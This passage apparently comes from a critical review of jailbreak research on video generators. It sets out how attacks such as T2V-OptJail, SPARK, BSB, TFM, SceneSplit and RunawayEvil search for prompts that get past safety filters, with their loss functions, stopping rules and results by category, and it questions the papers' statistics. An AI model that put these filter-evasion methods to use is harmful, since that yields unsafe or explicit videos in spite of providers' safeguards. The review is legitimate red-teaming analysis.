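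Fang and colleagues also used easier requests. Their six categories left out public figures and copyright, where every method does badly. In the test by Ying and colleagues, DACA averaged about 50% across the five categories the two papers share. Fang and colleagues also kept only the 70 of 90 requests for which every attack could produce at least ten usable prompts, which excluded requests that were hard for an attacker model to rewrite.

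In other respects their test was harder, since prompts had to pass a filter and videos had to match the intent of the request. If each request had ten independent tries with a 50% chance of success, almost every request would have succeeded. The seven methods they compared did not include direct prompts, so we can't tell from the 72.9% whether DACA did better than submitting the requests unchanged.

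### RPG-RT

RPG-RT is the only image attack in the table that clearly beats the baseline, and the only one that learned from a video generator. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned its attacker model on Veo 2, then used that model on all five systems, with up to 15 modifications per request. They therefore reran the full method on Veo 2 but reused at least the training on the other four systems. It is unclear from the paper how much the later modifications responded to each new target.

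The attack's gain was largest on Veo 2, the system it was trained on, at 28.7 points. It was 20.5 on Kling, 15.0 on Hailuo and 12.8 on Luma Ray2. On Sora 2 it was 3.6 points by the published average, or 4.5 when averaged from the category results. A gain that size is eight to ten requests out of 220 and could be chance. This order fits an attack partly tuned to Veo 2's particular filters, though Sora 2 may instead have had stronger filters.

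The results by category on Veo 2 support the same reading. RPG-RT raised the attack success rate from 5% to 65% for borderline pornography, from 10% to 75% for illegal activities and from 20% to 80% for political sensitivity. These three categories account for nearly 60% of the total gain. RPG-RT did ten percentage points worse than the baseline in sequential action and misinformation, the two categories where the baseline succeeded at least 65% of the time.

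The comparison strongly favours RPG-RT, because it had 15 tries and the baseline prompts had one. An attack that worked on 6% of independent tries would succeed at least once in 15 tries 60.5% of the time, close to RPG-RT's 61.8% on Veo 2. The result therefore doesn't show that a typical RPG-RT prompt is better than a benchmark prompt. More tries also give the judge more chances to mislabel a safe video as unsafe.

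Still, extra tries may not explain the whole gain. In a separate test of SceneSplit on Veo 2, Lee and colleagues found a success rate of 42.7% with one prompt per request and 46.4% with up to five prompts written without feedback from earlier failures. Requests that failed once mostly kept failing. If the same is true of benchmark prompts, repeating them would add little, and much of RPG-RT's lead on Veo 2 would come from what it learned there. Giving the baseline the same 15 generations would show how much of the lead comes from extra tries, and would require at most 3,300 clips per system.

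## How do attacker models search for prompts against a video generator?

Like RPG-RT, attacks designed for video learn from the generator's responses. A language model, called the attacker model, proposes a prompt, software scores the resulting video, and the attacker model uses the score to propose another prompt. T2V-OptJail, SPARK and RunawayEvil all work this way, but they score videos differently, so they keep different prompts and scoring errors affect them differently.

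### T2V-OptJail's twenty rounds

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking the Text-to-Video Generative Models*, described the first version of T2V-OptJail in May 2025. They presented a revised version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. GPT-4o is the attacker model, and the search takes these steps for each original request:

1. The program scores the original request.
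2. GPT-4o looks at the earlier prompts and their scores and proposes a paraphrase, the candidate, that should score higher.
3. GPT-4o writes five variants of the candidate with slightly different wording.
4. The program scores all six prompts on the target and averages the scores.
5. The prompt with the best average goes into the next round. After 20 rounds, the search returns the highest-scoring prompt.

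The variants address a problem that the researchers noticed in an earlier form of the attack. The same prompt, submitted repeatedly, produced some unsafe videos and some safe ones, so a single high score could be luck. Suppose one candidate for the red balloon scores 90, but its variants score 40, 40, 50, 45 and 35, so the six scores average 50. If another candidate and all its variants score 60, that candidate wins, although the first had the highest single score.

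The videos differed even when the text was identical, and generating six clips from the same prompt would measure that inconsistency directly. The variants instead change the wording and the random noise together, which also lowers the average score of a prompt that works reliably but only in its exact wording.

The published selection rule is also ambiguous, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to interpret it. The rule selects the prompt with the best average, but a candidate and its five variants share one average. That average can rank one round's set against another's, but it can't determine which of the six prompts goes forward. In the first version, the average replaces the candidate's own score, which suggests that the candidate goes forward and the variants only test it. If a variant can also go forward, each round gives the search five more chances to find a good prompt.

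### The loss, with a worked example

The program calculates a loss for each prompt and converts it to a score from 0 to 100, with lower losses getting higher scores. The revised version's loss is

L = (1 − s_prompt) + 3·F + (1 − F) × [ 2·(1 − s_video) + 1·(1 − r) ]

F is 1 if the filter blocks the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. s_prompt measures how similar the new prompt is to the original request, and s_video measures how similar a caption of the video is to that request. Both are CLIP cosine similarities, and the model VideoLLaMA2 writes the captions. The last term uses r, the share of frames that match the request, to favour content that stays on screen.

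Suppose the original request is for a red balloon drifting over a park. Candidate prompt A produces that scene, but the balloon leaves the frame halfway through. Candidate B produces a red balloon that stays in view almost to the end, but it is over a garden. The filter blocks candidate C.

| Candidate | F | s_prompt | s_video | r | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
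| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | – | – | 0.05 + 3 = 3.05 |

B wins even though it is less faithful to the request in both wording and content. The first version of the attack had no frame term and set the other weights to 1, so A would have won with a loss of 0.3 against B's 0.5.

Candidate C has the wording closest to the request but by far the highest loss. Because similarities range from 0 to 1, the two video terms can add at most 3, which is the penalty for a blocked prompt. The search therefore strongly favors prompts that pass the filter, then ranks those by what the video shows.

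The real similarities were lower and may have varied less than in this example. T2V-OptJail's average caption similarity was between 0.257 and 0.269 on the four targets. A similarity difference of 0.02 between two candidates for the same request changes the loss by 0.04, while a balloon visible in another tenth of the frames changes it by 0.1. The frame term may therefore determine which candidate is chosen in many close cases, despite having the smallest weight.

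Liu and colleagues chose the weights by running tests on Open-Sora. Raising the filter weight increased the success rate but lowered similarity, and raising the caption weight did the opposite. They chose 3 and 2 as a compromise between success rate and similarity.

### What the search gained

The table compares the two versions on the 700 benchmark prompts and shows how the revised one did without variants. GPT-4o judged the videos.

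| Target | Benchmark prompts | First version | Revised, without variants | Revised, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 1.5 | 47.7% | 53.6% | 51.7% | 55.9% |
| Luma 1.0 | 32.9% | 40.3% | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Kling 1.0 | 29.3% | 34.7% | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | 55.7% | 64.4% | 61.1% | 67.1% |

The first version's paper advertised a 39-point improvement on Pika over DACA, which did worse than the unchanged benchmark prompts. The improvement over those prompts was 5.9 points.

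The NeurIPS abstract by Liu and colleagues reports improvements of 11.4 points as judged by GPT-4o and 10.0 as judged by people. Both figures are for Open-Sora, where the researchers supplied the filters and tuned the attack's settings. The improvements on the three commercial systems were all smaller.

Variants added 3.5 to 6 points, or about 40% to 53% of the full method's lead over the benchmark prompts. They also raised the number of prompts scored per round from one to six, so some of the gain could come from trying more prompts. Giving the version without variants the same number of generations would separate that effect from the benefit of averaging. In tests on Open-Sora, the gains levelled off after about 20 rounds and five variants.

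The revised version did 2.3 to 3.2 points better than the first. Liu and colleagues added the frame term and changed the weights at the same time, so we can't tell from these results which change helped. Average similarity fell slightly on all four targets, which is consistent with the heavier filter weight.

The two sets of results may also not be independent. Across the 14 categories and four targets, the success rates judged by GPT-4o rose in 45 comparisons, stayed the same in 11 and never fell. The rates judged by human reviewers never fell either. The average gain was only one or two videos out of 50 per category, so two fresh runs of a random generator should have produced at least a few decreases. The researchers may have kept the successes from the first version and searched again only for the requests that had failed, which would raise the rates even if the new loss were no better.

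The results also vary widely by category. Requests for pornography succeeded 52% of the time on Open-Sora but 10% on Luma and 12% on Kling. On Luma, requests for copyrighted or branded content succeeded 90% of the time, and requests for misinformation 80%. Liu and colleagues suggest that Luma and Kling have stronger filters than the other two models. For Luma, this explains the pornography result much better than the result for logos, which the company may not have tried to block at all.

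### SPARK's shorter search

Ying and colleagues' SPARK, earlier called VEIL, searches a more restricted space. Every prompt has three parts. One sets an innocuous scene, and the other two hint at the unsafe content without naming it. GPT-4o changes one part at a time because rewriting the whole prompt at once often destroyed its meaning.

The search tries to minimize

L = −h + 0.5·(1 − s), subject to t ≤ 0.2

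SPARK estimates whether a filter will block a prompt before generating a video. GPT-4o rates how malicious the prompt looks (t), and SPARK discards any prompt with t above 0.2. For the remaining prompts, VideoLLaMA2 captions the generated video, and GPT-4o rates the caption's harmfulness from 0 to 1 (h). SPARK also measures the similarity between the caption and the original request (s). T2V-OptJail has no such screening step and submits each prompt to find out whether a filter will block it.

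In each round, GPT-4o proposes three candidates. The search stops as soon as one has a loss of −0.3 or less, or after three rounds. Otherwise, the candidate with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next round. The search therefore generates at most nine videos, compared with about 120 for T2V-OptJail.

Here is how the stopping rule would treat three clips if h measured how clearly the caption breaks a ban on red balloons:

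| Clip | h | s | Loss | Does the search stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kite over the park | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 + 0.15 = 0.05 | No |
| A red balloon tied to a shop counter | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 + 0.35 = −0.35 | Yes |
| A red balloon over the park | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.7 + 0.05 = −0.65 | Yes |

The shop counter clip ends the search even though the attacker asked for a park, so if that clip comes first, the search never reaches the better one. Ying and colleagues don't name the encoder they use to compute s. Some encoders tend to give higher similarities than others, so the threshold of −0.3 is hard to reproduce.

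The published algorithm can also lose its best prompt. At the end of each round, it adopts the best of the three new candidates without checking whether the previous starting point was better. Suppose the best losses in the three rounds are 0.1, −0.2 and 0. The search returns the prompt from the third round, although the second round's prompt had the lowest loss. Saving the best prompt across all rounds would fix this without extra queries.

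The researchers tested different stopping thresholds on a smaller set of prompts, with 15 from each category.

| Stopping threshold | Pixverse | Hailuo | Kling | Seedance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 15% | 20% | 14% | 16% |
| −0.2 | 28% | 36% | 25% | 27% |
| −0.3 | 38% | 48% | 34% | 34% |
| −0.5 | 22% | 30% | 20% | 21% |
| −0.7 | 10% | 14% | 8% | 9% |

An easy threshold understandably does badly, because the search accepts weak prompts. The drop at strict thresholds is more surprising. Ying and colleagues attribute it to the search running out of attempts before it finds a good enough prompt. But a search that stopped at −0.3 would have returned a prompt that often worked, and continuing past that point shouldn't make the prompt useless.

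Losing good prompts between rounds could explain part of the drop. It probably doesn't explain why the −0.7 threshold did worse than −0.1, since the best of three prompts from the last round should be about as good as a weak prompt from the first. The researchers may have counted every search that missed the threshold as a failed attack, even if its final video showed otherwise. In that case, the results at strict thresholds depend on the counting rule as well as prompt quality.

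### SPARK's results on hosted and open models

In the main test, on 700 prompts, SPARK succeeded 52% to 60% of the time on four hosted systems. On average, its success rate was 23 percentage points higher than that of direct prompts.

| System | Direct prompts, 700 | SPARK, 700 | SPARK, smaller set of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse V5 | 28% | 52% | 38% |
| Hailuo 02 | 33% | 60% | 48% |
| Kling 2.1 Master | 35% | 58% | 34% |
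| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 34% | 52% | 34% |

The lead was only 3 to 6 points on the unfiltered open models, with success rates of 45% on Wan, 50% on CogVideoX and 55% on HunyuanVideo. An attack that works mainly by evading filters should produce this pattern.

On Pixverse, Ring-A-Bell beat SPARK on public figures (26% against 20%) and DACA beat it on copyright (28% against 24%), although Ying and colleagues describe SPARK as the best method in every category. DACA also clearly beat SPARK on political sensitivity on the open models. Hinting may be a poor way to request a particular person or logo, because the attack counts only if the model reproduces that person or logo accurately.

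Pornography shows the opposite pattern. Direct prompts succeeded 22% of the time on both Hailuo and Kling, while SPARK's succeeded 94% of the time on Hailuo and 92% on Kling. The team's own tests found no input filter on either system. If those tests were right, SPARK's indirect wording had no text check to evade, and its videos must have looked different enough from the direct ones to pass the output filter. They may have been milder but still explicit enough for GPT-4 to count them as unsafe. The final verdict didn't require a video to match the original request, so the 94% may include videos that show less than the attacker asked for.

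The smaller set raises a more serious doubt, because SPARK's success rate there was 12 to 24 points lower than in the main test with the same default settings. If the 210 prompts were a random sample of the 700, chance would normally produce a gap of no more than about six points. On Kling and Seedance, SPARK's 34% on the smaller set was no better than the direct prompts' results in the main test, although the researchers report no direct-prompt results for the smaller set.

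The results for pornography on Hailuo suggest that sampling can't explain the difference. In the main test, a 94% success rate means that three of the 50 prompts failed, so any 15 of them would include at least 12 successes, or 80%. The smaller test reports only eight successes out of 15, or 53%. If those 15 prompts came from the original 50, the researchers must have generated new videos or judged the old ones again, and found far fewer successes. Hosted systems can change between runs, and so can a judge accessed through an API. Until someone repeats the main test, it is better to treat 52% to 60% as the higher of two measurements than as SPARK's typical rate.

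### Removing parts of the search

The smaller set is still useful for comparing versions of SPARK. Removing the similarity term, so that the search optimized only for harmfulness, cut success to between 0% and 2% on all four systems. Increasing the term's weight to double or more also lowered success. On Kling, for example, it fell from 34% to 20%, and Ying and colleagues say the search then settled on sanitized videos.

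Removing the term also makes it easier to stop. The search normally stops when

h ≥ 0.3 + 0.5·(1 − s)

With a similarity of 0.6, the caption needs a harm rating of at least 0.5, but without the similarity term, 0.3 is enough. The full method also needs only 0.3 at that similarity when the threshold is −0.1, and it still succeeded 14% to 20% of the time at that threshold. Stopping too early therefore probably explains only part of the collapse.

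The success measure may explain another part of the result. Ying and colleagues report a "targeted" success rate, which could mean that a video had to match the original request to count. If so, a search that ignores the request would fail almost by definition. The result shows that searching for harmfulness alone works poorly when an attacker wants a specific scene, but the search may still have found unsafe videos.

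Varying the limit on t gave less clear results. At a strict limit of 0.05, success fell to between 6% and 17% because the program discarded too many useful prompts. Relaxing the limit beyond 0.2 changed little. On Pixverse, success fell from 38% to 35%, a difference of about six prompts. The researchers attribute such losses to the target systems' filters, but input filters can't explain losses on Hailuo and Kling if those systems had none.

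Their explanation of the three-part structure has a similar problem. On Hailuo, removing the scene-setting part reduced success to zero in nine of 14 categories. They argue that the remaining hints then triggered a filter, but they found no input filter on Hailuo. The prompt may instead have lost its subject, leaving the model nothing to apply the hints to. Removing either of the other parts also reduced success considerably, in one case halving it for gore.

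### RunawayEvil's learned choice of strategy

T2V-OptJail and SPARK start almost from scratch with each request. *RunawayEvil*, which Wang, Qian and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, instead carries experience from one attack to the next. It targets image-to-video models, which animate a starting picture according to a prompt, so the attacker can alter both the picture and the text.

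RunawayEvil keeps a library of general strategies. A small policy, trained by reinforcement learning, selects a strategy based on the starting picture. A language model that can read images then writes a prompt and instructions for editing the picture. A judge model classifies each resulting video as safe or unsafe. The policy receives a large reward for an unsafe video and small penalties for extra attempts, suspicious wording and visible changes to the picture. Another language model derives new strategies from past successes and adds them to the library.

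The researchers trained the system on 5,000 picture-caption pairs from COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, and tested it on 200 others. Success rates on four open models ranged from 81% to 93%, depending on the model and judge. The best image attack in each comparison trailed by 38.5 to 68.5 percentage points.

These figures measure something different from the earlier ones because COCO captions are harmless. The attacker has no unsafe request to preserve, and any unsafe video counts as a success. The image attacks were designed to disguise unsafe requests, which COCO doesn't contain. On MM-SafetyBench, which does contain them, those attacks succeeded 78% to 87% of the time and RunawayEvil succeeded 88% to 96% of the time. RunawayEvil's lead over the best image attack was only 6 to 11 points.

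Learning which strategy to choose seems to contribute little. In tests on Wan and DynamiCrafter, choosing strategies at random gave an average success rate of 71.5%, and the trained policy raised it to 74.2%. On Wan, the results were identical for all three judges. Adding new strategies to the library raised the average to 87.2%, so most of the improvement came from having better strategies to choose from.

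Wang and colleagues also tested how much feedback helps. The average success rate was 46% with one attempt, 67% with ten attempts and no feedback, and 87% with the full feedback loop. These results suggest that repeated attempts and feedback each add about 20 percentage points, but the full loop's maximum length is unclear, so it may have had more than ten attempts. RunawayEvil's policy only picks the approach, whereas the model that He and colleagues trained for TEAR writes the prompts.

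### How wrong captions and scores mislead the search

The three attacks give their attacker models different information:

| | T2V-OptJail | SPARK | RunawayEvil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the text | Similarity to the request | Rating of how malicious it looks | Penalty for suspicious words |
| Feedback on the video | Blocked or not, caption similarity, share of matching frames | Harm rating and similarity of a caption | Safe or unsafe |
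| When the search stops | After 20 rounds | At a low enough loss, or after three rounds | At the first unsafe verdict, or at a set limit |
| Unsafe original request | Yes | Yes | Not in the COCO test |

T2V-OptJail assumes that a video resembling an unsafe request will be unsafe too. This assumption can fail when a caption repeats the request's subject and setting but the harmful action never happens. SPARK checks for harm separately, but it has GPT-4o rate the caption, so GPT-4o can't detect anything the caption leaves out.

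Suppose the target generates a video of a kite over a park, but VideoLLaMA2 describes it as a red balloon. In T2V-OptJail, this mistake might raise the caption similarity from 0.2 to 0.8, which lowers that prompt's loss by 1.2. Averaging over this video and five correctly captioned ones reduces the effect to 0.2. A single mistake therefore has limited influence, though the search could still select the candidate, particularly because it picks the best result from many rounds.

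The same mistake can end SPARK's search immediately. If the harm rating rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and the similarity rises too, the loss falls from 0.3 to −0.6. The search then returns a prompt that produces a video of kites, without using its remaining attempts.

A caption can also omit a balloon that appears in the video. SPARK may then discard a working prompt and continue from a worse one. In T2V-OptJail, the other five videos can partly compensate for the omission. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that captioning and scoring errors add noise, and expect better models to make the attack more precise.

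The effect of these errors on the published success rates depends on which judge gives the final verdict. In SPARK, the separate GPT-4 judge will usually recognize a kite, so a captioning mistake tends to turn a possible success into a failure. In RunawayEvil, as in SceneSplit, a false alarm ends the search and counts as a success. During training, false alarms also reward the policy for choosing the strategies that caused them.

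The judges in RunawayEvil often gave very different results. For DACA on Wan, Qwen-VL labeled 11% of the videos unsafe, Gemma 16.5% and LLaVA 41%. If all three rated the same videos, Qwen-VL's and LLaVA's labels differed on at least 30% of them. RunawayEvil's high rates with all three judges don't remove the concern about this disagreement, because the attack could keep trying until the judge in use labeled a video unsafe.

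Averaging over many videos protects T2V-OptJail from isolated mistakes, but it makes the search take a lot of compute. Peng and colleagues criticize earlier video attacks for relying on frequent generation or heavy scoring. SPARK generates fewer videos by relying on a single caption, so it has no second video to correct an error in that caption.

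## What changes when an attack targets consistency across frames?

An attack on an image generator has to get one picture right, but an attack on a video generator can also aim at how the pictures fit together. Papers on video jailbreaks call this temporal consistency, continuity or persistence, and they use these words for three different properties:

- Persistence means that the unsafe content stays on screen for much of the clip.
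- Coherence means that the frames fit together, so objects keep their shape and move smoothly.
- Order means that events happen in the sequence the request describes.

Suppose a user asks for a video of a red balloon drifting from left to right over a park, and the clip has six frames. The numbers below give the balloon's position in each frame, counting from the left, and a dash means it is out of view.

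| Clip | Frames | Share of frames with the balloon | Smooth? | Left to right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 2 3 4 – – | 4/6 | Yes | Yes |
| Reversed | – – 4 3 2 1 | 4/6 | Yes | No |
| Shuffled | 3 – 1 4 – 2 | 4/6 | No | No |
| Frozen | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 6/6 | Yes | No |

The frozen clip has the most persistence, although the balloon never drifts anywhere.

Fang and colleagues illustrate the special risk of video with a pickpocketing, in which someone approaches a pedestrian, touches their clothing and walks away. No single moment shows a theft, so the harm lies in the order of events. But their strict definition of success adds a condition about persistence rather than the order of events.

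### What each attack rewards

| Attack | What guides it | Persistence | Coherence | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2V-OptJail | Share of matching frames and similarity of a caption | Yes | No | Only if the caption reflects it |
| BSB | A guess at what the video will show, and captions of a few real clips | No | No | Only if the guess or caption reflects it |
| SceneSplit | GPT-4o's score for a series of frames | Not directly | No | Only if the category's definition requires it |
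| TFM | No score | No | No | No |

None of these attacks measures consistency across frames. They don't need to, because developers train video generators to produce frames that fit together. BSB and TFM exploit that consistency, since both depend on the model to connect one described state to another.

### T2V-OptJail's frame ratio

T2V-OptJail is the only one of the four with a term for persistence. The rest of its loss concerns the filter and the similarity of the prompt and caption to the request. Liu and colleagues define the frame ratio as

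r = (1/T) Σ 1[ sim(frame t, request) > δ ]

T is the number of frames, and sim is the CLIP similarity between a frame and the text of the original request. The bracket equals 1 if the similarity exceeds the threshold δ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the six frames of the original balloon clip have similarities of 0.31, 0.29, 0.28, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.18. With a threshold of 0.25, four of the six frames count, so r is 0.67. The reversed and shuffled clips also get 0.67 because r doesn't depend on the order of the frames. The frozen clip repeats the first frame, so it gets 1. Since the loss includes 1 − r with a weight of 1, the frozen clip's loss would be 0.33 lower than the original's if the other terms were equal, and the search would select the frozen clip.

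The ratio also doesn't require the object to stay visible without a break. The balloon is visible for four frames in a row in the original clip, but for at most two at a time in the shuffled one.

Requests with several stages cause a different problem because the program compares each frame with the whole request. If the request is for someone to inflate a balloon, release it and watch it pop, no single frame can show all three events. A faithful clip might therefore get a lower ratio than one that lingers on the most recognizable stage.

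The term's effect also depends on the threshold δ, for which Liu and colleagues give no value. With a threshold of 0.30 instead of 0.25, only one of the six frames would count and r would fall from 0.67 to 0.17. If the threshold is so high that almost no frame passes, or so low that almost every frame does, the term adds nearly the same amount to every candidate's loss and has almost no influence on the search. A low threshold could also count frames that show only the park, since the ratio measures resemblance to the request, not harm.

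Liu and colleagues justify the term with an argument about cross-attention. They observe that in certain frames nearly all the attention falls on a few words of the prompt, and they infer that such a frame will probably be unsafe if those words express the attacker's intent. They show no measurements of this in the main text. The ratio doesn't use attention weights, which customers of a hosted system couldn't see anyway. In practice, the term counts matching frames, regardless of why they match.

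Liu and colleagues also list the term's weight among the settings they varied, but the main text gives no results for it. The closest substitute is a comparison with their first version, which lacked the term. As judged by GPT-4o, success rose by an average of 2.3 points in the benchmark's three temporal categories and 2.8 points in the other eleven. If the term had made events happen in the right order more often, the temporal categories should have gained more than the others. But the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion, and the versions also differ in other ways.

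### BSB and the missing middle

BSB, the attack by Peng and colleagues, relies on the model to fill in what happens between two described states. If a prompt describes a tall candle at the start of a clip and a stub at the end, a model that keeps its clips consistent has to connect the two. It will probably show the candle burning down, because that is what usually happens in such videos. In the attack, both described states look harmless, and the unsafe event happens in the part the prompt leaves out.

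An attacker model proposes rewrites of the two descriptions, and the program organizes them as a tree in which each branch is a further rewrite. The program explores this tree using Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, it follows the most promising branches to a pair with untried rewrites, adds a new pair and scores it. It then uses the score to update the average reward of every branch on the path.

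To choose a branch, the program uses the UCT rule, which adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried:

UCT = Q + c·√( ln N / n )

Q is the branch's average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the point where the branches divide. Peng and colleagues set c to 1.4. They also add a tiny constant to n to avoid dividing by zero. Here is an example with ten visits and three branches:

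| Branch | Average reward | Times tried | Bonus | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.87 | 1.47 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1.23 | 1.73 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 2.12 | 2.32 |

The program tries C next, even though C has the lowest average, because a single try is weak evidence. If C keeps doing badly, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to B or A. Each stage of the search has at most 30 simulations, so the bonuses stay large and the program explores widely.

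Scoring a pair doesn't require a video. A language model guesses the event that the two descriptions imply, and the reward is

R = F × (0.5 × relevance + 0.5 × harm)

F is 1 if both descriptions pass a text filter that the researchers run themselves, and 0 otherwise. Relevance is the similarity between the guessed event and the original request, and harm is a language model's rating of the guess. For example, a relevance of 0.8 and a harm rating of 0.6 give a reward of 0.7, or 0 if the filter blocks either description.

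The language model's guess can be wrong, because the video generator may fill the gap differently. Peng and colleagues therefore occasionally generate real clips for the best few pairs. A captioning model describes each clip, and the program scores the caption with the same kind of reward. If none of the clips succeeds, the best pair starts another round of text search.

Neither reward depends on how long the unsafe event lasts. A caption could mention something visible only for a moment, and the search would treat it like something that lasted the whole clip. GPT-5, the final judge, may also call a clip unsafe when the event is visible in only one frame.

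BSB had the highest average success rate on all four commercial systems. SceneSplit was the strongest rival, as rerun by the same team.

| System | Benchmark prompts | SceneSplit, rerun | BSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 39.2% | 56.0% | 69.6% |
| Sora 2 | 32.7% | 52.3% | 60.4% |
| Seedance | 36.1% | 51.4% | 61.3% |
| Kling v1 | 35.3% | 56.0% | 64.6% |

Peng and colleagues describe this as an average relative gain of 18.6% over SceneSplit, or about 10 percentage points. BSB's lead averages 11.7 points in the eleven ordinary categories but only 3.8 in the three temporal ones. SceneSplit did slightly better in sequential action, at 69.5% against 66.0%, and led by 14 points in that category on Sora 2. SceneSplit describes a series of events, while BSB leaves the steps between its two states to the model, so BSB has less control over their order.

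Peng and colleagues also removed parts of BSB on Veo 3.1. Without the two-state structure, success fell from 69.6% to 45.2%, the largest drop of the three they measured. Replacing the tree search with greedy rewriting gave 52.7%, and leaving out the checks on real videos gave 60.4%. (A rate of 45.2% is impossible with exactly 700 prompts and one video each, since 316 successes would be 45.1% and 317 would be 45.3%, so the team may have used a different number for this test.)

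The 24-point drop is far too large to be chance, but it has at least two possible causes. Removing the two states took away the temporal structure, but it also made the wording more explicit. The program then searched over rewrites of the original request, which names the unsafe event, while the full attack leaves that event out of the text. A filter could have caught more of the prompts because of the wording alone.

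### TFM's two parts

TFM, published by Chen and colleagues in March 2026, exploits the same tendency to fill gaps but uses no search or feedback. One part keeps only the beginning and end of the event, and the other makes the remaining wording milder. The published averages are 52% on Pixverse, 60% on Hailuo, 49% on Kling and 45% on Seedance, compared with 28% to 35% for direct prompts. Averaging the category results gives slightly higher figures for two systems, 50.7% on Kling and 47.9% on Seedance.

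Because TFM's two parts are separate, Chen and colleagues could remove one at a time. They also tested a version with a description of a middle frame. The table shows averages over the four systems.

| Version | Prompts per system | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 700 | 32.5% |
| Milder wording only | 350 | 15.0% |
| Missing middle only | 350 | 21.0% |
| With a described middle frame | 350 | 31.5% |
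| Full attack | 700, apparently | 51.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that both parts are necessary and that the missing middle contributes more, but each part alone did worse than the direct prompts in the main test. Two changes that each reduce success could still work well together, but some of the drop may have a simpler explanation. On all four systems, the full attack has exactly the same average in the main test and in the test of its parts, so the researchers probably reused the earlier figure. They would then be comparing results on 700 prompts with results on a set of 350 that may have been harder or that the judge may have treated differently. SPARK, from an overlapping team, also did much worse on a smaller set with unchanged settings. Running the direct prompts and the full attack on the same 350 prompts would show how much of the drop is real.

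Hailuo apparently has no input filter, yet removing the milder wording there cut success from 60% to 24%. This result also conflicts with the explanation that milder wording helps by getting past text filters. As with SPARK, the wording may have helped by changing the video itself.

The test with a middle frame ought to be the most informative, because it partly fills the gap that TFM relies on, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this version also used the milder wording. If it did, describing the middle lowered success from 51.5% to 31.5%, as the gap-filling explanation predicts. If it didn't, the right comparison is with the version that had only the missing middle, and describing the middle raised success from 21.0% to 31.5%, which would contradict the explanation.

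TFM's results also can't tell us anything about persistence, since one unsafe frame was enough for a success.

### SceneSplit's better comparison

SceneSplit (Lee et al., ICLR 2026) describes more of the timeline instead of leaving a gap. It presents the request as scenes that each look harmless, then revises one scene at a time in response to the generated video.

| System | Benchmark prompts, one try | SceneSplit, up to 15 tries |
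|---|---|---|
| Hailuo | 40.9% | 84.1% |
| Kling v1.0 | 37.2% | 78.6% |
| Veo 2 | 33.1% | 78.2% |
| Luma Ray2 | 39.5% | 77.2% |
| Sora 2 | 30.5% | 68.6% |

To find out why the attack works, Lee and colleagues tested every combination of prompts with and without the division into scenes and the milder wording. They used 220 prompts with a single try each, so neither repeated attempts nor feedback could affect the result.

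| System and structure | Original wording | Milder wording |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 2, one description | 33.1% | 30.0% |
| Veo 2, several scenes | 37.7% | 42.7% |
| Hailuo, one description | 40.9% | 42.7% |
| Hailuo, several scenes | 53.6% | 56.4% |

Dividing the request into scenes raised the success rate by 4.6 to 13.7 points, while milder wording changed it by −3.1 to +5.0 points. Two independent runs of this size could differ by about nine points by chance, so milder wording could have no effect, but the three larger gains from dividing the request probably aren't luck. This is better evidence that structure matters than either BSB or TFM provides.

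In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues tested how scenes combine. They took five SceneSplit prompts with three scenes each and generated three videos for every combination of scenes. A single scene produced an unsafe video about 9% of the time, while all three together did so 73% of the time. If the scenes acted independently, the three together would have succeeded only about 24% of the time. Each scene evidently affects how the model interprets the others, although five chosen prompts are a small sample.

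The researchers also used captions to measure how much the three videos from the same prompt differed. Their measure, one minus the average similarity between captions, fell from about 0.23 for single scenes to 0.08 for all three scenes together. They interpret this as the scenes narrowing what the model can generate. That interpretation is reasonable, but the measure compares separate videos, so it doesn't show whether the frames within a video are coherent. Longer and more detailed prompts would also tend to produce more similar videos.

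All the combinations kept the scenes in their original order, so the experiment shows that the model uses the scenes together, but not whether their order matters. An unordered list of the same details might have worked just as well.

### Continuity or less explicit wording?

Even SceneSplit's comparison doesn't completely separate structure from wording. Dividing a request into scenes spreads its content over a longer text, which a filter may rate as less harmful even if nobody deliberately softens the language. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to score how harmful the original requests and finished prompts appeared. For gore, the original requests averaged 0.61, the complete SceneSplit prompts 0.35 and the individual scenes 0.11. The finished prompts had also been reworded and later revised, so these scores can't show how much of the reduction came from division alone.

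SceneSplit raised the success rate on LTX-Video, an open model with no filter to evade, from 41.3% to 82.3%. If SceneSplit had its usual 15 tries, repetition explains part of the gain. But an attack that only disguised its wording should have gained little, so the scenes probably also made the model more likely to generate the requested content. More detail could have that effect even if temporal continuity contributed nothing.

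If these attacks worked by controlling events over time, their advantage might be largest in the benchmark categories where the harm itself depends on time. The next table shows the average gain over unaltered benchmark prompts, in percentage points, calculated from the published results by category.

| Attack | Temporal categories | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| BSB | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| TFM | 10.2 | 22.5 |
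| SceneSplit | 35.0 | 42.3 |

None of the attacks gained more in the temporal categories than in the others. SceneSplit had less room to improve there, since the benchmark prompts already succeeded 52% of the time in the two temporal categories that Lee and colleagues tested. Less room to improve doesn't explain TFM's result, because direct prompts succeeded only slightly more often in the temporal categories than elsewhere. TFM gained most in pornography, which a single frame is enough to show. The average success rate there rose from 22.5% to 91%.

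These results make it unlikely that the attacks succeed by giving the attacker precise control over the order of events. They don't rule out gap-filling, because an attack can use the timeline to get unsafe content into a video even if that content doesn't depend on time once it is there.

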